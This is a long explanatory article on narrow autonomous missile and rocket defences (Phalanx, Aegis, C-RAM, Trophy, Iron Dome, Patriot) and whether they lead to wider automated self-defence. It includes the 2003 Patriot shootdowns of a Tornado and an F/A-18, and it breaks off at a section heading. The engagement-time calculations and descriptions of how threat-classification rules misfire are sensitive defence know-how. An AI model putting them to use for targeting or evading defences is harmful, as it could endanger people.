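# How narrow autonomous missile and cyber defence may lead to wider automated self-defence

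## What narrow autonomous defence is, and what widening it would mean

Narrow autonomous defence is the use of machines that select and stop incoming threats by themselves, within fixed limits on target, place and time. The standard example is a gun on a warship that tracks an approaching missile and fires at it without an order from the crew. The equivalent in cyberspace is software that blocks an intrusion into a computer network without waiting for an analyst's approval. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) trace the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, to American laboratories in the Second World War, and they found that at least 89 countries had such systems.

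Militaries gave machines this permission because people are too slow. A missile may leave a crew only seconds to respond. A saturation attack, in which more missiles or drones arrive at once than the defender can handle one by one, leaves even less time for each. The dispute is over whether the permission will spread to more kinds of target, to larger areas or whole forces, or to striking back at the attacker. Any of these would be wider automated self-defence. The most extreme form would automate a state's decision to use force against another state.

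### Who picks the target

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on these weapons, gives a common definition. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to fire at it or otherwise act against it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft is therefore semi-autonomous, however well it tracks the aircraft on its own. The Israeli Harpy, which searches a wide area and dives into any radar that fits its criteria, is autonomous.

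Much of the debate uses a second vocabulary, which places the human in, on or out of a "loop" of detection, decision and action.

- **Human in the loop:** a person must approve each engagement before it happens. In one mode of the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, the operator types a password to unlock the weapon and then gives the command to shoot.
- **Human on the loop:** the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A ship's close-in gun in automatic mode fires at missiles unless a sailor halts it. US policy calls such weapons operator-supervised.

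With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time, as with the Harpy once it is searching.

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) points out that engagements are often too short for a human supervisor to prevent the first wrong one, though the supervisor can shut the system down before it makes more.

A weapon's category also depends on how people use it, not just on its design. The July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The drone is close to an autonomous weapon in what it can do, but its users operate it as a semi-autonomous one. A changed setting or a new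 order can widen or narrow what such a weapon is allowed to do, without any new engineering.

A UN group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) has been drafting possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. In September 2026 the group's chair recorded that the working description is based on what a system can do. The group had considered proposals to look at a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them, according to a United Nations machine transcript. A defensive gun can therefore meet the description, although the 2025 draft left room to exclude certain types of system later. The talks have not yet produced a treaty. In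 November 2026 states gave themselves two years to develop an instrument, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### Three things called self-defence

When a ship shoots down a missile that is about to hit it, lawyers and officers call this unit self-defence. Armed forces usually leave it to the commander on the spot. The threat is visible and close, and the people operating the ship's defences are themselves at risk.

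Area defence protects people who have no part in operating it. Israel's Iron Dome, for example, covers towns and cities. The system estimates where each rocket will land to determine whether it is worth intercepting. Airliners and friendly aircraft may also be in the area, so the defender has to know much more about what is in the sky than a ship's gun crew does.

The third meaning applies to states. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and customary law requires the response to be necessary and proportionate. A government that invokes Article 51 may send forces far from the place of the attack, days or weeks later. It has to judge who was responsible, whether the attack was grave enough, and whether anything short of force would work.

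The different meanings of "self-defence" are easy to confuse. Lawyers disagree over whether unit self-defence is a separate right or a small-scale exercise of the state's right. Either way, a machine's success at stopping missiles is not evidence that it could judge who sent them or what a government may do in response.

### Five ways a permission can widen

| What can widen | Narrow end | Wide end |
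|---|---|---|
| What the machine defends | One crewed ship, vehicle or base | A city, a whole force, a country |
| What it may target | Missiles and rockets | Crewed aircraft and boats, then people |
| Area and duration | The space around one site, for the length of an attack | A region, for hours or permanently |
| Response | Blocking or deflecting the threat | Destroying it, then striking back at its source |
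| Level of decision | One engagement | A state's resort to force |

These can change separately. Area and duration, for instance, can grow without the machine becoming more sophisticated. Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that destroy radars. The American HARM missile has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes, and a pilot must fire it at a radar whose position is already known. The Harpy can cover 500 kilometres at no more than 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to search for a target. Its seeker does not need to be better than the HARM's, but the person who launches a Harpy does not know which radar it will hit. Both are offensive weapons, but the same reasoning would apply to a defensive drone on patrol.

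Permitted targets can differ even between two versions of one weapon. The Phalanx gun on American ships can engage fast attack boats as well as missiles. When it was adapted for land as the Centurion C-RAM, its permitted targets narrowed to projectiles in the air. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute this mainly to the greater danger on land of hitting the wrong target.

Defensive responses also differ in how far they go. Some defences only jam or mislead a missile, but most destroy it. A counter-attack goes further and targets the source of the attack. Israel's Trophy system, which protects tanks from rockets, can calculate the shooter's location. A counter-attack would need that information, but Trophy does not use it to fire back. In cyberspace, responses range from blocking a connection to disabling the attacker's machines, which is known as hack-back. The US directive on autonomous weapons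 excludes cyberspace capabilities, so its definitions apply to them only by analogy.

The human's place in the loop varies independently of all five. Active protection systems such as Trophy leave no time for anyone to approve a shot. Even one that reacts within 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away. Yet each system defends one vehicle, against one class of object, for an instant. By contrast, a cabinet might fully discuss a machine's recommendation to go to war and then follow it. Humans would be in the loop, but automation would have reached the highest level of decision. Scharre and Horowitz similarly distinguish between the human's control over a machine, the machine's complexity and the task it performs. A toaster and a landmine are about equally simple, and neither waits for human approval once activated, but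 their tasks are so different that nobody would regulate them alike.

The UN experts' draft contains a partly overlapping list. It asks states to limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself. The list does not include counter-attack or the resort to force, as one would expect from a draft about how parties fight once an armed conflict exists. Separate rules govern whether a state may use force in the first place.

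### The thesis and its rival

The idea that narrow systems prepare the way for wider ones goes back at least to *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that argued against fully autonomous weapons. It identified a class of "automatic weapons defense systems", such as Phalanx, C-RAM and Iron Dome, which sense an incoming munition and respond automatically to neutralise it. Human Rights Watch has called such systems "precursors" of fully autonomous weapons, and the two organisations used the word again for Iron Dome and Phalanx in *Mind the Gap* (2015), as Common Dreams (2015) reported.

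"Precursor" here means that systems such as Phalanx point towards killer robots, not that they cause them to be developed. When Human Rights Watch (2013) reviewed the first version of the US directive, it observed that the Pentagon regulated supervised defensive weapons more lightly than other autonomous weapons, and that this paralleled Human Rights Watch's own position. It would probably not have said this if it thought Phalanx was itself bringing killer robots about.

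The thesis is easier to get wrong when it is causal. The causal version holds that a working narrow system makes the next step easier because it leaves behind software and sensors, trained crews, an existing legal exception, and a record of success for officials to cite. Each step then becomes a precedent for another. In 2018 the lawyers Ashley Deeks, Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray predicted that machine learning would come to influence states' decisions to resort to force, the last row of the table.

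The rival view is that these systems work because they are narrow, so success in one setting is weak evidence of success in another. Much of the factual basis for this view comes from Scharre and Horowitz, who counted at least 30 countries that used or were developing defences with a human-supervised autonomous mode. This is a stricter criterion than the one behind the figure of 89. They found that all of these countries used the systems "very narrowly". The weapons protected bases and vehicles with people in them and targeted objects, not people, and the supervisors were close enough to disable the hardware by hand.

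Those limits also make the machine's task easier. Air defence systems generally identify a threat simply by its trajectory and velocity, and few harmless things fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. The same approach fails at a border or in a street, because how fast people move does not reveal their intentions. The sentry guns that Boulanin and Verbruggen examined recognised humans by heat and movement and could not tell a civilian from a soldier. The maker of the Super aEgis II sentry gun originally designed it to act entirely by itself. Prospective buyers, evidently not reassured by decades of automatic missile defence, worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. According to the company, every user then set the gun to require human approval.

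This evidence has limits too. Scharre and Horowitz described practice in 2015. They did not claim it would last, and they expected future weapons to have more autonomy. Customers may also become less cautious about a new gun once it has its own track record, roughly as the causal thesis would predict.

### Telling a cause from a forerunner

Narrow systems came first, but that order alone doesn't show that they led to any wider system, because a common cause could produce both. Faster attacks and cheaper computing would push a navy towards automatic guns and later push an army towards automated targeting, even if the guns had no influence on the army.

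Three kinds of evidence would support the claim that narrow systems cause wider ones. The most direct is reuse, where the wider system runs on the narrow one's software or its sponsors obtain approval under a rule written for the narrow one. The second is officials' stated reasons, especially in internal documents, where they have less cause to cite a reassuring precedent after the fact. The third is comparison, because if the claim is true, forces with long experience of narrow systems should adopt wider ones sooner than similar forces without it. Automatic air defence was in 89 countries' arsenals by 2017, but far fewer countries operate anything wider, so having a narrow system is plainly not enough to produce a wider one, though it might still help.

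The opposite findings would support the rival view: permissions that stay the same for decades while the technology improves, operators who restore human approval when a system moves to a new setting, and wide systems that did not develop from narrow defensive ones. The Harpy appears to be one such system, since it resembles a longer-flying radar-homing missile more than any ship's gun. So does the V2U, a Russian attack drone that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can find and strike targets by itself. One evident use for that ability is to keep working where the operator has lost radio control, a problem that did not arise from missile defence.

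A recent American document shows how hard it can be to tell whether narrow defence led to wider autonomy. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 and now envisages a move from humans who initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The change would extend the on-the-loop arrangement of a ship's gun to the choice of targets for attack, which is consistent with the thesis. But the reasons that Bloomberg quotes from the doctrine, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI, would apply even if no one had ever built an automatic missile defence. To show causation, one would need evidence that the planners used missile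 defence as a model or reused its technology or rules.

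## Phalanx, Aegis and Iron Dome: weapons that intercept missiles by themselves

On 21 October 1967, two Egyptian boats fired three Soviet-designed missiles at the Israeli destroyer Eilat off Port Said and sank her. Until then, navies had built their air defences to shoot down piloted aircraft. Small missiles flying fast and low were a different problem, and even a minor navy could field such missiles. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the sinking panicked the world's navies. The US Navy tried both missiles and guns as a defence. The gun it adopted was Phalanx, which General Dynamics developed from an Army anti-aircraft vehicle. The Navy put a prototype on a ship in 1973 and installed the first production guns on the carrier Coral Sea in 1980.

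### How Phalanx works

Phalanx combines a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun, two radars and a computer on a single mount, so it can fight without help from the rest of the ship. A sailor loads it and sets it to automatic. NavWeaps gives the sequence that follows:

1. **Search.** The upper radar turns 90 times a minute and detects an object about 10 nautical miles away (18.5 km). The software starts to track it.
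2. **Threat evaluation.** The software applies three tests. Is the object getting closer? Could it hit the ship, given its heading and speed? Does its speed fall between a set minimum and maximum? The software discards anything that fails. The crew can change the speed limits by hand.
3. **Lock.** At about 5 nautical miles the second radar locks on to the target. The computer can process up to six threats and ranks them.
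4. **Firing.** At about 2 nautical miles the gun opens fire, at up to 4,500 rounds a minute.
5. **Correction of aim.** The second radar follows the incoming missile and the outgoing stream of bullets together. The computer measures the gap between them and moves the gun to close it, a method called closed-loop spotting.
6. **Kill assessment.** The software counts the target as destroyed if it vanishes from the radar, or if its speed and course change abruptly as the airframe breaks up. The gun then turns to the next threat or stops.

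None of the three tests identifies the object. Phalanx does not read the identification signals that friendly aircraft transmit, so a friendly jet flying at the ship within the speed limits could pass all three and be shot at. The crew can prevent that mistake by leaving the gun off until they expect an attack, but then a missile they do not expect could get through. In 1987 the Phalanx on the American frigate Stark was in standby and did not fire when Iraqi aircraft hit the ship with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 sailors.

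Two other accidents killed no one. In February 1991 the battleship Missouri released a cloud of decoy material against an Iraqi missile, and the Phalanx on the frigate Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at the cloud. Four rounds hit the Missouri but injured no one. In 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, and both crew members ejected safely. The review board found that the gun had been under manual control and that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early. There are too few cases to compare manual with automatic control, but the worst loss came when the gun was not switched on.

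### How many seconds a crew has

A ship's radar cannot see a low-flying missile until the missile comes over the horizon. A standard approximation gives that distance in kilometres, with heights in metres:

distance ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

The constant allows for the slight bending of radar waves around the Earth. For an antenna at 20 metres and a missile flying at 5 metres, the distance is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, just under the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres a second covers it in 31.

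| Stage | Distance from ship | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile crosses the radar horizon | 27.6 km | 92 s | 31 s |
| Phalanx's search radar detects it | 18.5 km | 62 s | 21 s |
| Second radar locks on | 9.3 km | 31 s | 10 s |
| Gun opens fire | 3.7 km | 12 s | 4 s |
| Missile is 2 km away | 2.0 km | 6.7 s | 2.2 s |
| Missile enters the gun's effective range | 1.5 km | 5.0 s | 1.7 s |
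| Missile is 1 km away | 1.0 km | 3.3 s | 1.1 s |

NavWeaps lists the gun's effective range as 1,490 metres. A bullet takes at least 1.3 seconds to travel that far, which is presumably why the gun starts firing while the missile is still well beyond that range. At 4,500 rounds a minute, the gun can fire about 370 rounds at a slow missile between its entering effective range and hitting the ship, and about 125 at a fast one. A taller mast helps only a little, since raising the antenna from 20 to 30 metres moves the horizon out by about 4 km and adds less than 5 seconds of warning against the faster missile.

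On 30 January 2024, a cruise missile fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen came within a mile of the American destroyer Gravely before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it, according to *The U.S. Navy's Last Line of Defense*, an article by the gun retailer GunMag Warehouse. At 300 metres a second, the missile would have reached the ship five or six seconds later.

Nobody could usefully approve each burst in that time, especially when several missiles arrive together. But a trained crew can do a good deal in the 92 seconds shown in the top row of the table, so the argument for an automatic last-ditch gun does not necessarily apply to the missiles that a ship fires at longer range.

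Published reaction times don't show how much automation those longer-range weapons need. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) lists six seconds for both the French Crotale and the British Rapier missile systems. The Crotale automates the process and gives its operator a brief chance to veto, while the Rapier's operator decides whether to engage and, in one account, keeps the crosshairs on the target with a joystick. Manufacturers may measure from different starting points, so the matching figures are only weak evidence that a weapon can be quick without being automatic.

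### Aegis: rules written before the fight

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, controls those longer-range missiles, among other things. The Navy built it to protect carriers and their escorts from salvoes of cruise missiles launched by Soviet warships and bombers, as Rear Admiral Tom Druggan explained in the *Maritime Security Dialogue* at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Its radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021).

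The crew controls Aegis through "doctrine statements", if-then rules that they enter into its central computer. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a serving commander, lists what a rule can refer to: an object's position, altitude, course, speed, identity, reply to a friend-or-foe signal, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. For example, the crew might set the computer to engage any object that approaches from a given sector, below a given height and above a given speed, and does not send a friendly reply.

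Paul Scharre, a co-author of the 2015 study of autonomy in weapons, described the settings in *Army of None* (2018).

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the radar tracks | Directs each engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Must still take an action before the missile launches |
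| Auto-Special | Fires at any threat that meets the rules | Watches, and can stop it |

Despite its name, Auto SM keeps a human in the loop, and only Auto-Special puts the human on the loop. A captain can apply different settings to different threats at the same time, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning.

Most of the human judgement therefore comes early. Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts the rules from intelligence about the region, and the captain approves them. They prepare one set for ordinary conditions and another for a saturation attack, which the captain can activate with one button. On arrival, the crew tests the rules against local air and sea traffic to see whether anything harmless would trigger a launch. The test is safe because a hardware switch keeps voltage from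 reaching the weapons until someone inserts and turns a key. Only the captain, or the watch officer the captain has authorised in writing, may activate the rules.

This is a form of control, but it differs from approving a shot. The captain decides about a class of objects in advance, and the computer later determines whether a particular object belongs to that class. The captain will not catch an error in the rule, or an object that nobody thought of when writing it.

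*Hands on the Trigger*, a 2026 ARI policy paper, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military has fielded a weapon. Aegis is a partial exception because its crews rewrite the rules for each deployment. In 2003, operators of the Army's Patriot missiles could only choose among a handful of modes.

#### What crews do with the automatic setting

Scharre watched a crew use all four settings in a simulator under Captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer Ramage. In manual mode, the sailors identified the threat and launched a missile in well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half, and Auto-Special took a few seconds.

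A manual launch fits within the 92 seconds that a slow missile allows in the table above. It might not fit within 31 seconds, because the interceptor also needs time to reach its target. A Semi-Auto launch probably would, but barely. These timings were also for single, expected targets. Galluch's case for automation rested more on the number of threats than on speed. He told Scharre that manual control works for one or two missiles, but that a watch of ten or twelve people who are also directing fighters and fighting off patrol boats will miss things.

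Even so, the crew used Auto-Special cautiously. The watch officer kept a hand on the key and turned it back to safe as soon as the missile launched. In another run, the crew destroyed their own missile in flight. Galluch said he was comfortable sailing the Gulf for months with no rules active, as long as they were tested and ready.

Montgomery found that the same restraint is standard practice. The Navy normally requires a human decision before Aegis fires, although the system can fire without one. The operators she interviewed gave two reasons. They considered a lethal decision the commanding officer's responsibility, and they did not fully trust the machine, partly because they found it hard to foresee how the rules would interact and partly because weather and coastlines can make a radar show objects that aren't there. The Aegis community also remembers 1988, when the crew of the cruiser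 Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

This navy has had a much wider permission available for decades and has mostly chosen not to use it, which is good evidence that narrow systems can stay narrow.

Montgomery thinks the restraint is a mistake. She argues that policymakers who insist on human judgement assume there is time for it, and that supersonic missiles have made this assumption obsolete. She opens with a hypothetical attack on a destroyer near a Chinese-held reef in the South China Sea. The captain has set Aegis to require permission and has left the firing key off, and when the alarm sounds, the ship has less than five seconds to respond.

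A made-up scenario proves nothing by itself, and a captain who expected an attack could have activated the rules in seconds. Her argument is stronger for surprise attacks, such as the real one on the Stark. Navies that took her advice would be using automatic fire on peacetime patrols, where airliners and other countries' aircraft are much more likely to be nearby, even though they need not extend it to new kinds of target.

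### From ships to bases, and to small boats

The US Army faced rocket and mortar fire on its bases in Iraq, so in 2004 work began on a land version of Phalanx, the Centurion C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar). The first units reached Iraq in the summer of 2005 and defended sites including Baghdad's Green Zone. By 2008 there were more than 30 in the region, and a spokesman for the manufacturer, Raytheon, told Navy Times that they had defeated 105 attacks. In 2007 Germany began developing its own system, MANTIS, to protect its bases in Afghanistan. Operators assess the situation and decide whether to switch MANTIS on. It then fires without further approval, but they can shut it down quickly.

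In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, written for one of the Navy's weapons centres, Kunstmann (2025) says Phalanx was so successful that the Navy adapted it for C-RAM, for a missile launcher called SeaRAM and as a mount for lasers. SeaRAM keeps the Phalanx radar and replaces the gun with eleven missiles. Watts and Bode cite estimates that SeaRAM and Phalanx are about 85 per cent the same and that SeaRAM can reach 9 km. One would expect this kind of reuse if narrow systems do lead to wider ones.

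The hardware spread more than the permission to fire automatically, however, since the land version, C-RAM, fires only at projectiles. The Army also changed the ammunition. The Navy's solid rounds fall into the water, but over a city they would fall on people, so C-RAM fires shells that self-destruct in the air.

A version of Phalanx that the Navy first installed in 1999 added a camera, which widened its targets to include fast boats, helicopters and drones, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). Watts and Bode note that early models of this version needed a person to point the gun at small boats through the optical sight. The new control stations also let operators look at a target before engaging it. When the Navy added small boats, which are harder to recognise than missiles and might belong to civilians, it also gave more of the work back to the crew.

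Automation also widened from a single gun to everything a ship can use against a missile. A Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes the Ship Self-Defense System, which recommends engagements to the operators. In automatic mode, the system can fire the ship's weapons, jam the missile's radar and launch decoys by itself.

### Vehicles

Active protection systems do for a tank roughly what Phalanx does for a ship. A sensor on the vehicle detects an incoming rocket or missile, a computer evaluates its speed and path, and a launcher fires a small charge or a blast of pellets at it. Armies and navies seem to have developed similar defences separately because they had a similar problem. Boulanin and Verbruggen trace research on active protection systems to the 1950s, well before the Eilat sank, and say the first one entered service in 1978, two years before the Navy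 installed its first production Phalanx.

The best-known system is Israel's Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles from the guided anti-tank missiles and rocket-propelled grenades that armed groups have acquired. Israel's forces lost far fewer armoured vehicles in Gaza in 2014, when Trophy protected their Merkava tanks, than in Lebanon in 2006. The two wars differed in other ways, so Trophy doesn't explain the whole difference. Its use in 2014 reportedly caused no civilian casualties.

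Some armies did not want active protection systems despite their success. Of the 17 models that Boulanin and Verbruggen identified in 2017, seven were in use, and developers had finished another six that nobody had formally acquired or used. The United States had pioneered the technology but had not fielded it. Its officers worried about the very short reaction time, enemy countermeasures, and explosive charges going off near civilians and friendly troops. The US Navy had used an automatic gun for 37 years by then, but this had evidently not reassured the Army. By 2017 the Army was hurrying to buy active protection, probably because of the spread of anti-tank weapons and Russian activity in Eastern Europe.

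### Iron Dome and the rockets it ignores

Israel first deployed Iron Dome in 2011, after Hezbollah's rocket fire from Lebanon in 2006 and years of rocket fire from Gaza. Phalanx only has to work out whether an object could hit its ship, but Iron Dome has to predict where each rocket will land.

The prediction is possible because an unguided rocket cannot change course once its motor has burned out. The radar measures its height *z*, its upward speed *v* and its horizontal speed *u*. If one ignores air resistance, the time until it reaches the ground is

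t = (v + √(v² + 2gz)) / g

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The rocket will land at a horizontal distance of *u* × *t*. Suppose it is 3,000 metres up, still climbing at 200 metres a second, and moving horizontally at 300. It has about 52 seconds left and will come down about 15.7 km further on. An error of 1 per cent in the horizontal speed moves that point by nearly 160 metres, enough to confuse a field with a street. Real software must also allow for drag and wind, but the estimate improves with each new measurement. A missile that can manoeuvre undermines the whole method.

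If a rocket is predicted to land on open ground, Iron Dome can let it fall and save its interceptors for rockets that threaten people. This means it can wrongly ignore a dangerous rocket as well as fire at the wrong object. The first error is much less of a risk with Phalanx. Someone must therefore decide in advance which areas to defend, and the computer applies that decision to each rocket.

Human operators still make several decisions. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that a commander decides to activate an air defence system and can stop it at any time. Iron Dome's crews can approve each launch or let the system fire under their supervision, depending on the type of threat and how close it is. Crews of such systems also supply the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, which the computer uses to work out where it can safely shoot. It is unclear how often Israeli crews use each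 mode, because militaries publish very little about their rules of engagement.

A city's defence also faces a different time pressure from a ship's. The rocket in the example leaves 52 seconds, which is long enough for a person to approve an interception, but not if dozens of rockets are in the air. The pressure to automate it therefore probably comes more from the number of rockets than from their speed.

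### How far the weapons spread, and what stayed fixed

The most-cited count of these weapons is now nine years old. Boulanin and Verbruggen compiled it for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, from a year of reviewing published sources and interviewing experts. By April 2017 their dataset held 381 systems with some autonomous function, including unarmed robots, in use or under development in 12 countries. They found automatic air defences in 89 states, 63 of which had more than one type. Their map of those states combines "automatic" and "semi-automatic" systems, so a country could be among the 89 without owning anything that fires by itself. Watts and Bode's later catalogue names at least 60 states, but the lower number does not indicate a decline because the catalogue covers only 28 selected systems.

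Such counts show who owns a weapon, not what its crew may let it do, but they do suggest that the idea spread unevenly. Boulanin and Verbruggen found ten states with active protection for vehicles, compared with the 89 that had air defences, and only three models of sentry gun for use against people. They also judged that air defences still worked on the same principle as in the 1940s, although radars and computers had improved.

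Through all these moves the weapons went on firing at objects, though some of those objects, such as aircraft and boats, have people in them. Watts and Bode also record that Russia's state arms exporter advertises a naval gun, the AK-630M-2, for use against exposed soldiers on shore. The gun's automatic mode may well not extend to soldiers, since crews can direct the original AK-630M from an optical post when they fire at the shore.

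Each engagement also stayed short, lasting only seconds for a gun. But moving to land probably did widen the permission by keeping the weapon switched on for longer. A ship's captain can activate the automatic setting for one expected raid, while a base that may come under mortar fire at any hour has reason to keep its gun ready day and night.

Human supervision also remained, though on a tank it means little more than being able to turn the system off, and someone must be there to do it. Published details on Trophy suggest that on an uncrewed vehicle, the system shuts itself down if the link to the remote operator fails, leaving the vehicle unprotected.

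## Patriot in 2003: friendly aircraft shot down, and what the accidents show

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and, by the Army's count, destroyed them all. They also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Army had come to rely on Patriot's automatic setting, while Aegis crews mostly kept theirs in reserve.

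### A setting borrowed from nuclear defence

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls a contractor's engineer telling him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant for use at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when its operators would have accepted almost any risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where aircraft fly. The Army included the automatic mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War scenarios.

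This is direct reuse, one kind of evidence for the claim that narrow systems lead to wider ones. But studies that Hawley worked on found the logic too "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army at first advised crews not to use automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds. Near misses with friendly aircraft were reported, but no accidents. Hawley says the Army came home "very full of itself". It kept using automatic mode while cutting training and putting less experienced soldiers in the crews. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the danger, but it had no effect.

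### The Tornado

Officially, Patriot had only narrow permission to fire in 2003. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), an independent panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. Its role was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out what happened as it began its descent from about 18,000 feet:

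1. **Classification.** Patriot's computer matched the Tornado's flight path to that of an anti-radiation missile. The criteria covered the many such missiles in the world, not just those that Iraq might have, so they were very broad.
2. **Identification.** The system sent a friend-or-foe signal and got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used.
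3. **Display.** The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
4. **Decision.** They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Had they waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board of inquiry thought that a crew with a fuller picture of the air traffic would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado.

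Published accounts disagree about the timing. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says the crew had less than ten seconds, while The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction. The British figure of one minute is probably the best for the decision itself, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. Hawley's figure comes from a passage about ballistic missiles, and the Tornado never looked like one on the crew's screen. The difference matters because a minute gives a crew time to ask a question if someone is available to answer.

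US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The software had put the aircraft into a class of target that the crew was allowed to shoot, although nobody had widened the permission to include aircraft. A rule that limits a weapon to missiles therefore works only if the weapon can tell missiles from other targets.

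### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before any missile was fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley explains how this safeguard contributed to the next accident. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion's fire, intending only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor, a new type with its own seeker, searched for the missile, found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

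However, according to Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet itself for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, so in this version the officers meant to fire. Hawley's own 2007 report also says that the system misclassified the aircraft, and does not mention a false track.

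The public record is not enough to establish which account is right. The confusion over modes is specific enough to be credible, and Hawley had studied the inquiry documents. Under either account, agreement between the batteries was poor confirmation, because they used the same kind of radar and software and could make the same mistake. The F/A-18 was not an isolated problem. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had travelled with a Patriot battery, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles.

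In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot took for an enemy one. Nobody was hurt.

### How two errors became 18 per cent of the shots

Two of the eleven American Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, or 18 per cent. Yet coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only one in every 20,500. The first figure looks terrible and the second looks excellent, and both are correct. The share of shots that hit friends is roughly

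F × p / (F × p + M)

where *F* is the number of friendly flights, *p* is the chance that any one of them gets shot down, and *M* is the number of enemy missiles, assuming that the system engages all of them. With 41,000 flights, a chance of 1 in 20,500 and nine missiles, the result is 2/11. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same error rate would have produced a share of about 0.2 per cent. To get the share down to 1 per cent with only nine missiles, the error rate would have had to fall to about 1 in 450,000 flights.

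This is a simplification, since many of those flights never went near a Patriot. But it shows why the Defense Science Board thought Patriot's "largely automatic" operation was poorly suited to this war, though defending against a heavy missile attack would require it. It also shows why the nine interceptions in Iraq, like the Army's confidence after 1991, were weak evidence that the automatic mode was safe around aircraft.

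### Why the crews believed the screen

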